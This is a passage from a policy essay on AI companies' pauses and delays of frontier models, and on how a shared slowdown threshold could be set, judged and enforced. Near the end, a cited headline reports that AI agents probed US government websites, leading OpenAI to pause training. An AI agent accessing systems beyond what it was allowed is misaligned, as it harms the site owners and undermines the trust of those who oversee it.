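| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's leadership, under its framework | Probably | Until the model met the bar | A postponed launch |
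| Anthropic's November delay | Anthropic, as Amodei announced | No | At least six weeks | A later next model, and over 100 staff moved |

As far as the public record shows, the companies made all five decisions themselves, which is good evidence against the claim that executives will always release. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a long delay, since none of these pauses clearly lasted longer than the few months that separate the leading companies. Three of the pauses also followed incidents that had embarrassed the company, when continuing might have harmed it more than stopping.

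The November delay may have hurt Anthropic very little. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though rumors that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may have affected the price. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway, which outsiders can't rule out.

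Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six weeks. He estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose would delay it by about two months. These estimates are medians from an uncertain model, and Lifland favors a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

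### Thresholds for everyone

In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, all within a day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. But a company gives nothing up by agreeing in public, and one that slows down needs to know at what point its rivals will do the same.

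In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In a later policy statement, it promised to build voluntary standards with other frontier labs "with or without government support", and to advocate compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". In effect, developers would share a threshold, so a company that reached it could expect its rivals to stop there too.

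That wording does not specify who would judge whether a model had passed the threshold. If each developer judged its own models, a shared threshold would change little. Anthropic and METR could not distinguish 1.97 from 2 when they measured how much AI had sped up research, so a company that wanted to continue could choose the lower figure. Anthropic warns in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

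Letting rivals judge each other would create the opposite problem, because each would gain by having the other stopped. Honest mistakes could also end the agreement if a company resumed its own work whenever it suspected its rival of breaking the rules. If it had a 5% chance each month of suspecting its rival wrongly, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

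Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could start doing this voluntarily. That would fit OpenAI's proposal well, provided the third party could inspect every company and publish its decision about a company without that company's consent.

The people who write the threshold also have interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. A company in second place may therefore distrust even a sensible threshold if the leader helped draft it.

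Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. An auditor can count chips and hours more easily than judge whether a model is dangerous, so rivals would have less to argue about. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so a limit could hold back harmless research while a company found a way to build a dangerous model with less computing power.

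Neither kind of limit would bind a developer that refused to join. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. In September, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).
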